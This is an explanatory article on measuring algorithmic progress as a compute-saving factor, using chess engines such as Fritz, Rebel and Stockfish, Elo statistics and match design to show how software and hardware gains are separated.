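# How to measure algorithmic progress against compute

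## What it means for a newer system to need less compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in a program that lets it reach the same performance with less calculation. Researchers call the amount of calculation compute, and they measure it in arithmetic operations, chess positions searched, or time on a stated machine. Programs and the machines that run them have usually improved together, so a better result in a later year does not by itself show how much of the gain came from the program. To isolate the program's share, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much compute an older and a newer system need to reach it.

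### The compute-saving factor

The answer is a ratio. Let $C_{\text{old}}(P)$ be the compute the older system needs to reach performance $P$, and $C_{\text{new}}(P)$ the compute the newer one needs. Then

$$\text{compute-saving factor} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P)}{C_{\text{new}}(P)}$$

The fixed performance $P$ is the reference level. It can be a chess rating, the share of images classified correctly, or any other score that both systems can reach.

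Suppose an older chess program has to examine 8 million positions per move to play at a rating of 2,500, and a newer one has to examine only 500,000. The newer program cuts the compute needed for that rating by a factor of 8,000,000 / 500,000 = 16, or four halvings. The factor describes the reduction in compute, not how much better the program plays, and it could well be different at a rating of 2,000 or 3,000.

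Papers on language models call the same quantity compute-equivalent gain, a framework that goes back to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function of compute. If the old method reaches some performance with compute $C$, the new method reaches it with $C/f(C)$, and $f(C)$ is the gain. In the chess example, $f(8\text{ million}) = 16$. Economists tend to start from the inverse of the compute needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as one divided by the compute needed to train a model to a given capability, so the ratio of efficiencies in two years is the compute-saving factor between them. Its example uses the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, where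 loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The paper estimates that the compute needed to match that loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year on average.

One could also fix the compute and report how much performance rose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out both approaches. The second is closer to how most research papers announce their results, but its gains are hard to compare across fields. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that different fields score performance in accuracy, rating points or loss, with no way to convert one into another. Even on a single scale, equal gains can mean different things. Raising a classifier's accuracy from 89% to 94% nearly halves its errors, while raising it from 94.99% to 99.99%, also a gain of five points, cuts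 them by a factor of about 500.

Compute ratios avoid this, because a sixteenth of the compute means the same thing in any field. They can also be multiplied by gains in hardware speed. If the newer chess program runs on a machine ten times as fast, it reaches the rating of 2,500 in 1/160 of the old time. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would have contributed a factor of 11 over the same years, for a combined gain of 484. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware, larger spending on hardware and better algorithms into a single growth rate of "effective compute", at roughly tenfold a year.

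Multiplying the gains from individual improvements within one system is less safe. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes to language models one at a time, and the separate factors multiplied to 21.7. A model with all of the changes improved on the same older baseline by a factor of only 7.9.

### How a chess engine works

Chess is a convenient example for learning the method. In a 2021 post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to 10,000 dollars for a convincing measurement of this kind. He conceded that chess is not the domain most relevant to future AI, but it has an unusually long history with a clear and consistent measure of performance. One commenter replied that this is selection bias, since a field with a long, even record is likely to be one where no single idea ever cut the required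 compute enormously. That seems a fair warning about applying numbers from chess to other fields, but chess can still be used to explain the procedure.

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and searches for a move to play. It generates the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies, forming a tree in which each position it examines is a node. At the ends of the branches, it applies an evaluation function that gives each position a number, high if White stands better and low if Black does. It then works backwards through the tree, keeping the highest number among the continuations when White is to move and the lowest when Black is. This procedure, called minimax, gives a number to each move available now, and the engine plays the best one for its side. The engine searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out.

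The tree grows very fast. The starting position has 20 legal moves, and later positions usually have more. At 30 moves per position, eight half-moves already give about 656 billion lines of play. The developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, say that an engine examining millions of positions a second would get stuck at a depth of eight or perhaps ten if it looked at everything. So engines drop, or prune, branches that seem unpromising and search others less deeply. According to the developers, Stockfish 15.1 at high depths follows only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. A search to a nominal depth of 50 then takes about $1.5^{50}$, or 640 million, nodes, while a full search at 30 moves per position would take a 74-digit number of nodes. As a result of pruning, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a full search would have found.

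Algorithmic progress in chess comes from better pruning, which lets an engine play equally well while searching fewer nodes, and from better evaluation. Older engines evaluated positions with handwritten rules about material, pawn structure and king safety. Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to use a small neural network that its developers trained on a large set of positions. Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, describes the network as slightly slower than the old rules but far more accurate, worth hundreds of rating points. The amount of calculation per node therefore varies between engines.

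An engine also has several kinds of memory. The hash table stores positions the engine has already examined, so that it need not search them again when a different order of moves leads to the same position, as often happens. An endgame table is a database of perfect play for positions with few pieces, built by working backwards from checkmate. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* gives a size of about 17 terabytes for the tables that cover up to seven pieces. An opening book stores good moves for roughly the first ten moves of a game. Endgame tables and opening books contain the results of calculation done before the game began, and the engine's count of nodes includes none of that calculation.

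### The Elo scale

The usual reference level in chess is an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is thus the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) spells out. If $d$ is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

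$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equal players have $d = 0$ and an expected score of 0.5. For a gap of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.562, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64. For a gap of 400 points, it is 1/1.1, or 0.91. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) describes the 400-point gap as odds of 10 to 1, since 0.91 is about ten times the weaker player's expected score of 0.09.

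The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player would change no prediction. For the same reason, a rating from one group of opponents does not apply to another group unless a common player links the two scales. The formula also does not determine the number of draws. An expected score of 0.75 over four games can mean three wins and one loss, or two wins and two draws.

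Draws greatly affect the Elo gap between strong engines. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing win. The winner scores 58.5 points out of 100, which the formula converts to a gap of only about 60 Elo points. Elo ratings are good for checking that two engines play equally well, but they are much harder to interpret as a measure of how far engines have advanced.

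### Scaling curves

A chess engine plays better when it has more time, so its strength is a scaling curve, which plots performance against compute, rather than a single number. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so each doubling of compute takes up the same distance. An engine's curve tends to flatten. One commenter under Christiano's post put the gain from a doubling at about 300 Elo points when compute is very small, about 70 in the range where engines normally operate, and about 30 after some ten doublings.

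With two curves on one graph, the compute-saving factor is the horizontal distance between them at the reference level, and the vertical distance is the gain in performance at equal compute. Suppose both engines in the invented example gain 70 points per doubling over the relevant range. The older engine needs four more doublings than the newer one to reach 2,500, so if both examine 500,000 positions per move, the older one plays 4 × 70 = 280 points lower, at 2,220. The newer engine would score about 83% against it. If the curves had different slopes, the horizontal distance, and therefore the factor, would vary with the reference level.

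### Training compute and running compute

For an engine with handwritten rules, the relevant compute is what it uses during the game. A neural network uses compute both in training and when it runs. Training compute is what the developer uses once to produce the finished model, by running a procedure that goes through examples and adjusts the network's many numerical settings. Running compute, which many papers call inference compute, is what the user needs each time the model answers a question or evaluates a position. Modern Stockfish involves both, since its developers train its network on graphics processors and the engine then uses it on an ordinary processor.

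The common unit for training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all of a neural network's work. Hernandez and Brown counted FLOPs by multiplying the operations needed for one training image by the number of images in the set, and then by the number of passes through the set before the network reached the reference level. (The same letters sometimes stand for operations per second, which is the speed of a machine and not an amount of compute.)

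A newer system can need less compute to train without needing less to run, so an estimate has to state which one it measures. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency for both and then studies training. Hernandez and Brown also chose training, because they cared more about which systems could be produced than about what those systems cost to run. Running compute is the relevant quantity for someone who wants to know how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with existing models.

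### Why forecasters want the number

AI systems improve through better methods and through bigger machines and budgets, and forecasters need to separate the two to predict what would happen if one slowed down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year and the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether progress could keep accelerating on a constant amount of hardware if AI systems took over AI research. A common test divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A result above 1 means that each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, which can more than supply the next doubling of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the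 Intelligence Explosion*, applies the test to the compute used to run models and gets 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which includes values on both sides of 1. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model about whether such an acceleration occurs, more than its five other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues include the same ratio in a longer condition that also accounts for how much research gains from more capable models, and their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* draws on the history of the chess program Stockfish, because chess is one of the few fields with good enough records for a direct estimate. Tadepalli lists the resulting figure as 0.83, somewhat below the threshold, with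 an interval that reaches 1.12.

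## Choosing the two systems and the level at which they are compared

A new chess engine usually runs on a much faster machine than an old one did, and its developers tune it for that machine. The compute-saving factor therefore depends heavily on the reference level. The new engine benefits only from ideas that work with little compute when the reference is the strength of an old engine on an old computer, but it also benefits from ideas that help only when compute is plentiful if the reference is its own strength on a new computer. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed playing one match at each level and reporting both ratios.

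### The two matches

The first match starts from the old engine on its native hardware, the kind of machine its developers designed it for. The experimenter gives the new engine less and less compute until the two play equally well. The second match starts from the new engine on its own native hardware, and the experimenter gives the old engine more and more compute until it catches up. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the strength of the old engine on its native hardware and $P_{\text{new}}$ the strength of the new engine on its own. The two matches then give

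$$F_1 = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P_{\text{old}})}{C_{\text{new}}(P_{\text{old}})} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_2 = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P_{\text{new}})}{C_{\text{new}}(P_{\text{new}})}$$

Native hardware fixes the numerator of $F_1$ and the denominator of $F_2$, so each match has only one unknown. Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. If the new engine needs just 1% of the old hardware to equal the old engine, $F_1$ is 100. If the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to equal the new engine, $F_2$ is 10,000. (His post asks how much compute one engine needs to "beat" the other, but in the discussion under it he spoke of scaling the engines until they are well matched.)

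He wanted to divide progress in chess engines into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Better software in his sense would also have helped on the old machine, while adaptation covers changes that help mainly on the new one. One commenter gave memory and processor cores as examples of adaptation: old engines used far smaller hash tables, and Stockfish is unusually good at using many cores.

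$F_1$ measures better software alone, because the new engine runs on the old machine's resources. $F_2$ measures better software and adaptation together. Neither ratio includes the contribution of bigger computers, which is how much more compute the new machine supplies than the old one. With the invented numbers, dividing $F_2$ by $F_1$ leaves a factor of 100 for adaptation. That probably overstates adaptation's contribution, since flattening scaling curves can make $F_2$ larger than $F_1$ even if nobody adapted anything. Christiano expected most published rates of software progress to lie between the two ratios, depending on the hardware the researchers used.

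$F_1$ was the one he most needed for forecasting. He wanted to know what a huge increase in software research would achieve, and gains from adapting to bigger computers may not continue if the computers stop growing. But he pointed out that $F_1$ can also come out too low if programmers have stopped optimising for small machines. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives some reason to think they have. Engine developers want to win competitions, some with games of up to 90 minutes, and they test their changes in very fast games that still allow a few million nodes per move. Hippke thought that nobody optimises for less than that, and guessed that running a modern engine unchanged on an old computer wastes a factor of a few.

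Christiano's solution was to let the new side use a different engine in each match. It should use the current champion on the new hardware and, on the old hardware, whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny computer, ideally one that a team is still improving for such machines. A commenter suggested Stockfish 11 for the old hardware, because the neural network in later versions needs more memory than a 1997 machine had.

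### Picking engines of equal standing

Both engines should be close to the best of their day. If the old engine was mediocre when it was new, the ratio will also include the gap between it and its stronger rivals, which isn't progress over time. Christiano suggested comparing Fritz, the winner of the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with the version of Stockfish that won Season 20 of TCEC, a long-running engine competition.

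Winning a championship is weak evidence that a program was the best, though. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) record, *8th World Computer Chess Championship*, lists 24 programs and only five rounds. Fritz scored 4 out of 5, level with Star Socrates, and won the play-off. A prototype of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, came third. Its designer, Hsu (1995), estimated in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* that the prototype had about a 50% chance of winning the tournament and nearly every other team about 4%. He says it had beaten Fritz soundly in test games but lost to it in the last round after its opening book ended at an unlucky moment. Hsu is not neutral, but *Bulletin Autumn‧Winter 1995* (1995), published by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which hosted the event, also credits Fritz's win over the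 favourite to a better opening library.

This makes Fritz's title a poor reference level, especially since Christiano wanted to exclude opening books from the experiment where possible. A rating based on many games is better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes a description of the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list as one of the few statistically significant measures of engine strength, particularly compared with tournaments.

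### Picking machines of equal price

The championship's results also depend on both the program and the computer it ran on, and the computers differed greatly in power. Fritz ran on a 90 MHz Pentium, an ordinary PC processor. According to ICGA's *Star Socrates*, the runner-up used a supercomputer with 1,824 processing nodes at Sandia National Laboratories. The ICCA (1994), the association behind the event, had announced in a news release that most entrants would use microprocessors in the hall and others would connect to supercomputers elsewhere.

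Christiano did not want to compare an engine on a very expensive old machine with one on a cheap modern machine. Suppose the old system is Deep Blue instead of Fritz. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes Deep Blue as 30 processors working with 480 chips made for chess, when a common PC had a single 300 MHz processor. A modern program that matches Deep Blue while running on a PC uses far less compute, but part of the saving reflects IBM's budget. A team willing to spend that much will accept a wasteful program if it plays slightly better, while a company selling chess software for home computers can't. Christiano later remarked that the ratio would be much more extreme with Deep Blue as the reference.

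In *A closer look at chess scalings*, Hippke used only processors that cost less than 1,000 dollars at the time. This rule still leaves some room for judgement. For 1997, he considered both a pair of 200 MHz Pentium Pros and a single 200 MHz Pentium, which differ by perhaps a factor of two in compute.

### Time controls and a third engine

An engine's compute per move is its machine's speed multiplied by its thinking time, so the time control, which sets how long each side has, matters as much as the processor. Christiano wanted similar time controls for the two eras. If one era's competitions allowed much longer games, he preferred to shorten them, because developers can't run enough long games to tune an engine for them. He was less worried about engines that think during the opponent's turn, which he thought could change the answer by a factor of two at most.

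He also wanted to check each pairing against a third engine. Two engines may be equal in a direct match and still score differently against other opponents, particularly if one descends from the other and exploits its weaknesses. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) shows the size of this effect by comparing two ratings of the same progress. In the Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones, version 13 is 631 Elo points above version 3. On a rating list that includes many other engines, the difference is 379. At 70 points per doubling of compute, the 252-point discrepancy equals 3.6 doublings, or a factor of about 12. Adjusting compute until the two engines score equally in a direct match avoids some of this inflation, but only games against other opponents can show how much remains.

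The choice also depends on whether the old program still runs. Hippke also favoured Fritz, but found that versions before 2001 could not communicate with the standard tool for playing engines against each other. He used Rebel 6.0 instead, since its author had written an adaptor for it. Rebel seems a reasonable substitute, as it finished one point behind Fritz in 1995. Older programs are harder to obtain. Cray Blitz was champion in 1983, but a commenter who contacted one of its programmers learned that the source code for that version is gone, and the oldest available version is from 1989. He could find only a later rewrite of Kaissa, the 1974 champion.

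### What the comparison with 1995 found

Christiano would have accepted a clean and transparent experiment as a complete answer. He planned to pay the full prize of 10,000 dollars for one, after a waiting period in which other people could earn money by finding faults in it. He planned to pay at least 1,000 dollars for any plausible version of the experiment, or even for a pointer to public data that gave a similar number.

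A commenter pointed Christiano to *Measuring hardware overhang*, in which Hippke had played Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself and older engines. Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. His 2021 rerun, with better speed measurements, moved the date to 1997. Christiano said he would probably give Hippke 1,000 dollars, and that the same work would have earned about 3,000 if it had been new. For the rest of the money, he wanted the second match, published raw data, stricter controls for memory and endgame tables, and a public call for criticism.

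Christiano shared the result in a comment in December 2021, with graphs made by Hippke. They compared Fritz, the 1995 champion, with Stockfish 8, from 2016. He had avoided the later versions with neural networks so that the comparison would include only the compute used during play, not training. From the graphs, he estimated that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's spending by a factor of far more than 1,000.

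A 50-fold reduction in compute over 21 years is 5.6 halvings, or one every 3.7 years. This agrees fairly well with an earlier graph by Hippke, in which Stockfish 8 matched the engines of around 2000 with about 30 times less compute. A program equal to Fritz would have had only Fritz's chance of winning the championship, which Hsu thought was small, so the estimate is better read as the reduction in compute needed to play at Fritz's strength.

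Christiano's assumption that the time controls of the 1995 championship were similar to Stockfish's "STC" looks doubtful. STC stands for "short time control", one of the settings Stockfish's developers use for testing, according to its *Creating my first test*. Hippke put such tests at around 30 seconds for a whole game. In ICGA's schedule, the last round began at four in the afternoon and the play-off at nine, which suggests that games lasted hours. If both engines had the same time per move in the graphs, the error largely cancels in the ratio. Otherwise, the factor of 50 could be substantially wrong.

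It is hard to check, because Christiano shared the graphs in a comment, where he said that he or Hippke should publish a summary at some point, and none seems to have appeared. The closest published material is Hippke's two posts from July 2021, one on how Stockfish 8 loses strength on slower computers and the other on Rebel.

Christiano gave no number for the comparison at the 2015 level of performance. He wrote that the old algorithms basically cannot be scaled up to modern performance, so software looks far more important than hardware by that measure.

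Hippke's experiment with Rebel shows the difficulty. He gave Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 equal time on a rented modern server, about two seconds per move. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 Elo points behind, give or take 63. If every doubling of compute were worth 70 points, Rebel would need 13.4 doublings to catch up, a factor of about 11,000, or more than six hours per move. If gains shrink to 30 points per doubling, as they appear to at high compute, it would need about 31 doublings, or well over a century per move. These extrapolations are crude, but they show why nobody has played a match in which Rebel gets enough time to equal Stockfish.

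Hippke slowed Stockfish 13 down until it played only as well as Rebel running on a modern computer. Rebel examined 16 million nodes per move and Stockfish 20,000, a factor of 800. This level of play is above what Rebel could reach in the 1990s and far below what Stockfish can reach now. The factor is larger than the 50 found at the 1995 level, as Christiano's reasoning would predict. But the two factors are only loosely comparable, because Stockfish 13 has a neural network and over four more years of development than the new engine used at the 1995 level, and some of the increase from 50 to 800 comes from those improvements.

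For a pair of engines closer in age, Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times the compute to equal Stockfish 13 (2021), and Stockfish 13 equalled Stockfish 3 with about 27 times less. The second figure rests on only ten games. A doubling of compute worth 70 Elo points raises the expected score from 5 out of 10 to 6, which ten games cannot reliably detect, so the true factor might easily be half or twice as large. The closeness of the two figures is therefore only weak evidence that adaptation contributed almost nothing over those eight years.

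### Whether chess is a fair example

The commenter who accused Christiano of selection bias also argued more broadly that the source of progress varies widely between problems. Progress on some problems has come almost entirely from hardware, because people knew a good method from the early days of computing. On others, the commenter claimed, a single paper cut the required compute by 20 orders of magnitude. Chess engines improved through many small tricks, most of them useless outside chess. Chess being easy to measure doesn't show that AI falls at the same point in this range, so anyone who wants to apply the chess result to future AI needs some other reason to think it does.

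Christiano agreed that board games are problems with an obvious first approach, so work on them started early. But he knew of very few huge efficiency gains on problems that people already cared about. In the cases he could think of, the breakthrough came before the problem mattered. He thought machine learning, too, was a slow accumulation of little tricks, which would make chess a better analogy than the commenter allowed.

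He also argued that clean data and steady progress are separate properties. Chess has a single scale, so its record is easier to read than that of image classification, where researchers have moved on to harder and harder tasks. That doesn't necessarily make progress in chess any more or less typical. He would also bet that someone who studies many fields will be more accurate about a new one than someone who dismisses each field as unrepresentative and so learns about none of them.

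This is a good defence of studying chess alongside other fields. But if researchers can only measure progress where it has been steady, studying more such fields will not correct the bias. Christiano did say he was interested in fields with large breakthroughs, and offered similar prizes for work on factoring numbers.

Another commenter objected that the proposed experiment leaves out neural networks, citing the board game Go. The open-source program KataGo, running on a single processor core with almost no search, reaches a level on a popular Go server that older programs cannot reach even on large clusters. The commenter attributed most of this improvement to hardware that made it practical to train large networks, since the search methods were old. If an experiment counted only the compute used during play, the whole improvement would look like software progress.

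Christiano's choice of Stockfish 8 avoids that mistake but leaves out the engines that most resemble current AI. He replied that he was mainly interested in how performance responds to research effort. If doubling the effort doubles performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks, and if such returns are rare, he would be more sceptical of seeing them there. He had seen no evidence that research on neural networks follows different rules from research on other software, and the commenter had offered none. But a few ratios from chess cannot settle the matter either, because they don't measure how much research went into the savings. Christiano seems to have recognised this, because he offered a separate prize of 100 to 1,000 dollars for an estimate of the total investment in chess engines over time.

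## Turning game results into a compute-saving factor

After choosing two engines and a reference level, an experimenter finds the compute-saving factor by playing the engines against each other at time odds, which means giving one engine less thinking time. Both engines run on the same machine, usually on one processor core, so the ratio of their thinking times is also the ratio of their compute. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the score is even, and the ratio at that point is the factor.

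Two matches, one on each side of an even score, are enough to estimate the factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older engine scores 44% with 16 times the newer one's time and 57% with 32 times. The Elo formula converts these scores to a deficit of 42 points and a lead of 49, so the older engine gained 91 points when its time doubled. The even score therefore lies 42/91, or 0.46, of a doubling above 16, and the factor is $16 \times 2^{0.46}$, or about 22.

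Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, used this kind of matching to convert search depth into nodes. Stockfish 17.1 searching to depth 12 finished 34 Elo points behind a copy of itself that examined 32,768 nodes per move. It finished 8 points behind at depth 11 against 16,384 nodes, and within one point at depth 10 against 8,192 nodes, so searching to depth 10 is about as strong as examining 8,192 nodes per move. Each match took 648 games, and Kominek decided that direct matching would take too long for the much older Stockfish 1.9.1.

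### The indirect route through ratings

A quicker method starts from a published rating list. If the newer engine is $G$ points ahead at equal time, and the older one gains $g$ points from each doubling of its time, then

$$\text{compute-saving factor} \approx 2^{G/g}$$

Rating lists give $G$ for hundreds of engines. For example, ChessBase's *Komodo 8* uses two ratings from CCRL, a public list based on games between many engines. The engine Komodo 8 was rated 3,232 and Shredder 9, roughly ten years older, was rated 2,725, a gap of 507 points.

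The weak point is $g$, because it sits in the exponent and differs greatly between engines. In 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* measured it by playing engines against themselves, with one copy getting twice the time of the other. The gains in Elo points for three of the engines were:

| Engine | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
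| Stockfish 11 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Shredder 9 is not in the table. If it gained 112 points per doubling, as Fruit did at the longest times, Komodo's lead would correspond to a factor of 23. At 54 points per doubling, the factor would be 670. Matching the engines at time odds avoids most of this uncertainty, because it uses $g$ only to interpolate over the last fraction of a doubling.

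### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

The factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 comes from the direct method. Hippke played the two versions against each other using cutechess-cli, and he gives a range of 30 to 35 for the factor.

All the games were blitz, lasting 30 seconds or less. Hippke strongly assumed that the result would also hold for longer games but had not tested it. Doubling both engines' time keeps the score even only if both gain equally. The table above makes equal gains doubtful, since Stockfish 14 gained 38 points when its time went from one second to two, while Stockfish 11 gained 88.

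The command that Hippke printed to illustrate the method can't be the one that produced the factor. It runs Stockfish 14, not 13, and it gives the new engine 20 seconds for 40 moves and the old one only 10, when the old engine should get more time. It is probably a template. The post also doesn't list the scores at each time ratio, so nobody can recompute the factor of 32 from it.

### How many games a match needs

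Hippke advises playing at least 100 games to get useful uncertainties. How useful they are follows from the statistics of a match. If a player wins a share $w$ of $n$ games, draws a share $d$ and scores $s = w + d/2$, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + d/4 - s^2}{n}}$$

In an even match of 100 games without draws, $w$ and $s$ are both 0.5 and the standard error is 0.05, or five percentage points. Near an even score, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so the standard error is about 35 Elo points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far, or 68 Elo points each way.

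Draws reduce the standard error, because a drawn game is closer to the average result than a win or a loss. If half of the 100 games are drawn, the standard error falls to 25 points. In *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*, Ajedrecista (2025) applied the same three-outcome calculation to a match with 99 draws and one decisive game. The standard error was only half a percentage point, but the winner's score was also only half a percentage point above 50%, so Ajedrecista rightly called the result statistically insignificant.

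To turn an Elo error into a compute range, divide it by the gain per doubling. At 70 points per doubling, an error of 35 points is half a doubling, so the factor could be off by $2^{0.5}$, or 1.4, in either direction. For a measured factor of 32 and 100 games, the ranges are:

| Share of draws | Standard error in Elo | Factor within one standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 23 to 45 | 16 to 63 |
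| Half | 25 | 25 to 41 | 20 to 52 |
| Four fifths | 16 | 27 to 37 | 24 to 43 |

Hippke's range of 30 to 35 is narrower than any of these. It allows an error of only about 8 Elo points each way. A standard error of 8 points requires about 2,000 games without draws, or 1,000 if half are drawn, and a 95% interval that narrow requires almost four times as many. He may well have combined several matches at neighbouring ratios, which would give more than 100 games, but he doesn't report the total or explain how he arrived at the range. Without that information, a range of about 20 to 50 seems safer.

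A high draw rate is less helpful than the table suggests, because it usually comes with a smaller gain per doubling. In the rebel13.nl matches at 8 against 16 seconds, Stockfish 14 drew 89% of its games with itself and Fruit drew 44%. At those draw rates, 100 games would give standard errors of about 11 Elo points for Stockfish and 26 for Fruit. Stockfish gained only 24 points from a doubling, so 11 points is nearly half a doubling, while 26 points is less than a quarter of a doubling for Fruit. The compute-saving estimate would therefore be uncertain by a factor of 1.4 for Stockfish and only 1.2 for Fruit, even though Stockfish's Elo difference is known more precisely.

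### Repeated games

These calculations assume that every game is an independent trial, but chess engines have little or no randomness. On one core, with a fixed number of nodes per move, an engine will normally choose the same move every time it searches the same position. Games played on a clock vary a little because the engine searches a slightly different number of nodes each time, but two engines that always start from the initial position may still repeat whole games.

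Hippke used no opening books, and his printed command contains no list of starting positions. If 100 games consist of 20 different games played five times each, they contain only as much information as 20 games. The standard error without draws is then 78 Elo points instead of 35. At 70 points per doubling, that is more than the effect of doubling compute. He doesn't report whether any games were identical. Anyone repeating the experiment should check, as comparing the game records takes seconds.

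The usual remedy is to start the games from a variety of positions. *StockFish 7 and time control*, which compares Stockfish 7 with itself at ratios from 1:1 to 16:1, used an opening book for one move by each side, purely for variety. Many testers also play each opening twice with colours reversed, so that a position favouring White helps both engines equally. The Stockfish developers report that version 18 gains up to 46 Elo points on version 17 and wins four times as many of these pairs as it loses. Because the two games in a pair share an opening, they may not be independent, so the error is best calculated from the spread of the pairs' scores.

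### Why versions of one engine exaggerate the gap

The gap between Stockfish 3 and 13 is wider in the developers' own tests (631 points) than on the CCRL list (379), probably in part because two versions of an engine share most of their code and so evaluate most positions alike. The newer version finds nearly everything the older one finds, and a little more, so it usually gains the advantage when their evaluations differ. An unrelated engine makes errors in different positions and will sometimes win by exploiting a weakness that both versions of Stockfish share.

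Selection probably adds to the effect. If developers keep the changes that score well against the previous version, some of those changes will be better at beating Stockfish than at beating other engines. But the 252-point difference may not all come from self-play, because the two sources also use different opponents, openings and time limits.

Playing more games doesn't help with this problem. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200429-1544* describes a testing service that plays each development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against Stockfish 14, which keeps the sampling error to at most 2.5 Elo points. In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Laskos put the 95% margin at 6 to 7 points for a tournament of 57 versions that each played 5,600 games. Both measure precisely how Stockfish performs against other versions of itself, but their margins don't include an inflation that could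 exceed 200 points.

Self-play is especially misleading on the indirect route if only one of the two numbers comes from it. Dividing the 631 points by an ordinary 70 points per doubling gives about nine doublings, or a factor of 517, which is sixteen times the 32 that Hippke found directly. But self-play also inflates the gain per doubling, and rebel13.nl calls its own ratings "imaginary" for this reason. If Stockfish 3 gained 120 points per doubling in self-play, about as much as Fruit did, the factor would be 38. Using the CCRL gap of 379 points with 70 points per doubling gives 43. Both results are encouragingly close to 32, although nobody seems to have measured the gain per doubling for Stockfish 3 itself over the relevant range.

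The one relevant figure Hippke published doesn't fit very well with the factor of 32. He reports that giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closes 189 points of the gap, and he uses that number to divide progress between hardware and software. Eight times the compute is three doublings, worth an average of 63 points each. A factor of 32 is five doublings, so the remaining two would have to close another 190 points, an average of 95 each, to make up the CCRL gap. The gain per doubling would then grow with compute, whereas it usually shrinks. The 189 points and the factor of 32 may be on different scales, or one of them may be somewhat off.

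The direct result may also be somewhat inflated. If Stockfish 13 is unusually good at beating Stockfish 3, then Stockfish 3 needs extra time to score evenly against it, and the factor of 32 is too high as a measure of general strength.

### A match of 1,000 losses

Before comparing the two versions of Stockfish, Hippke tried to measure a much larger gap. He ran Rebel 6 against Stockfish overnight at equal time, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Such a lopsided match is a poor way to estimate a difference in strength, because a nearly certain result provides little information. Without draws, 100 games give a standard error of 35 Elo points at an expected score of 50%, 58 points at 90%, and 175 points at 99%. An estimate at 99% therefore needs 25 times as many games to be as precise as one at 50%.

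A run of losses can still set a lower bound. Assume that the games are independent and that Rebel's only alternative to losing is a draw, with probability $p$. The chance of 1,000 straight losses is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. Rebel's expected score is half of that, 0.0015. The Elo formula then gives

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{1 - 0.0015}{0.0015} \approx 1{,}130$$

So the gap is above roughly 1,130 points at 95% confidence. If Rebel's rare successes were wins instead of draws, the bound would be about 1,010. Both figures are only lower bounds, since a gap of 3,000 points would produce the same 1,000 losses.

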